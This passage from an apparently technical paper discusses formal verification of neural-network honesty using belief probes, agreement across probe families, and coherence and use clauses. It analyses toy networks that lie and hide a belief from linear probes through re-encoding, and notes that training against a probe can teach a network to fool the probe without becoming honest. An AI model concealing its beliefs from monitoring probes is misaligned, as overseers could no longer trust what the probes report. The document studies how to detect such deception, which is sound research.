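The meaning of p is the hardest of these inputs to make precise. A verifier handles vectors, so R might contain every input whose numbers are within 0.01 of those for "Paris is in France". Most of these inputs correspond to no sentence, and it isn't clear what the network would believe about Paris when given one. If R is large enough to include "Paris is not in France", the proposition changes within the region while the specification keeps p the same. Defining R as a finite list of sentences avoids these problems, and a developer can check the specification by running the network on each one. But the result doesn't cover any other sentences.

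The word "deny" also needs a definition, which is easy to give if the network can only answer "true" or "false". If the network writes freely, a second classifier has to decide whether its reply denies p, and that classifier can make mistakes.

### Naming the decoder

The most direct fix is to include the decoder in the claim. The developer then says that the network satisfies the specification relative to g, τ and R, instead of calling it honest. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) similarly define whether an image classifier satisfies a rule relative to a stated set of inputs and a map that gives the strength of each concept in an image. Their definition permits any such map, and they check separately whether the one they use agrees with human judgements.

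This removes the dependence on description in one sense. If someone re-encodes the activations, they can re-encode the named decoder to match, and the verdict stays the same. The new decoder may not be linear, but it no longer has to be. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish reference networks for use in specifications. A regulator could not publish one honesty probe for all models, because a probe's weights fit one layer of one network. It could instead publish the training statements and the procedure, but then re-encoding could change the result again.

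The developer proves that, within R, the network never denies what this probe scores as true, but still has to assume that the probe reads the network's beliefs. Cheng and colleagues calculate the effect of a similar gap in their own method. Let γ be the probability that an input has the property but the classifier misses it. The proof doesn't cover such inputs, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the missed training examples are also safe. If a network believes p on half the inputs and the probe misses one in twenty of those, γ is 0.025. People can estimate γ for bends in the road by looking at the pictures, but nobody can label a network's beliefs that way.

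Training a network against a probe can also make the probe a less reliable measure of the network's beliefs, since the network may learn to change what the probe reads instead of becoming more honest.

### Requiring several decoders to agree

A developer could train probes from several families, such as linear probes and probes with one hidden layer, and fix them all before the check. The developer could then require the network to pass with each probe separately, or apply the specification only when all the probes score p as true. The second option is weaker than using any one of the probes alone, because adding a probe can only reduce the number of inputs to which the specification applies.

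Suppose we test the two lying networks with a linear probe and a probe that can multiply coordinates. If every probe counts separately, both networks fail, because the second probe can read ab from either of them. If the probes have to agree, the first network passes, because its linear probe never gives a score above ½. A more complicated re-encoding could still hide ab from both probes. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance the complexity of alignment maps against their accuracy, and choosing probe families raises the same difficulty.

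The proof is no harder in kind, since each probe adds one check and a probe with ReLU neurons is another part of the larger network. It shows that the result doesn't depend on which of the listed probes we use. We still have to assume that the probes don't share a mistake, which is doubtful if they all learned from the same labels, because popular opinion or the evaluators' opinion could mislead them all. Training probes on different kinds of evidence, such as labelled facts and bets, would make their agreement more informative than adding more families would.

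### Adding coherence and use

Coherence and use can also be written as formal clauses. For a linear probe, let z be the sum w · h + c for a statement and z′ the sum for its negation. The probe's probabilities for the two, σ(z) and σ(z′), add up to one exactly when z + z′ = 0. If |z + z′| is at most 0.4, their total is within 0.1 of one, because σ changes by at most a quarter of the change in its input. The coherence clause can therefore be written as two linear inequalities, −0.4 ≤ z + z′ ≤ 0.4. It involves running the network on both the statement and its negation, but two copies of a ReLU network can be treated as one larger ReLU network.

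Until recently, the standard format for verification problems could not express properties that involve several runs of one network. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to remove such limits. Benchmark designers had worked around them by building parts of a property into the network itself. One power-grid benchmark, for example, adds layers that calculate how far a proposed solution violates physical constraints.

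A proof of this clause shows that the probe's scores for a statement and its negation are coherent everywhere in R, which a test on a sample cannot show. The developer still has to assume that what the scores measure is the network's belief, because they could instead measure the average opinion of many people, which could be just as coherent.

To specify use, the developer fixes a direction θ and an amount α, and runs the later layers on h + αθ and h − αθ. After a request for an honest answer, the clause could require "true" for h + αθ and "false" for h − αθ. It could require the reverse after a request to lie. This takes four runs of the later layers and needs no new kind of verifier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues a related aim, provable guarantees about the circuits researchers find inside networks.

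The proof would show that the intervention has the required effect on every input in R, but not that θ represents belief, since a belief should affect much more than these four answers. A use clause also would not remove the dependence on description. In both of the networks that lie about cities, reversing the second coordinate reverses ab and therefore the answer, although a linear probe can read truth from only one of the networks.

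The result also depends on where the specification puts the coherence and use clauses. If they are conditions for having a belief, they belong in the "if" part, and an incoherent network passes automatically because it has no beliefs to deny. If they are separate requirements, the same network fails, even though incoherence isn't dishonesty. It is better to check both clauses first and give no verdict on honesty if either fails, because the probe has not met the conditions for reading the network's beliefs.
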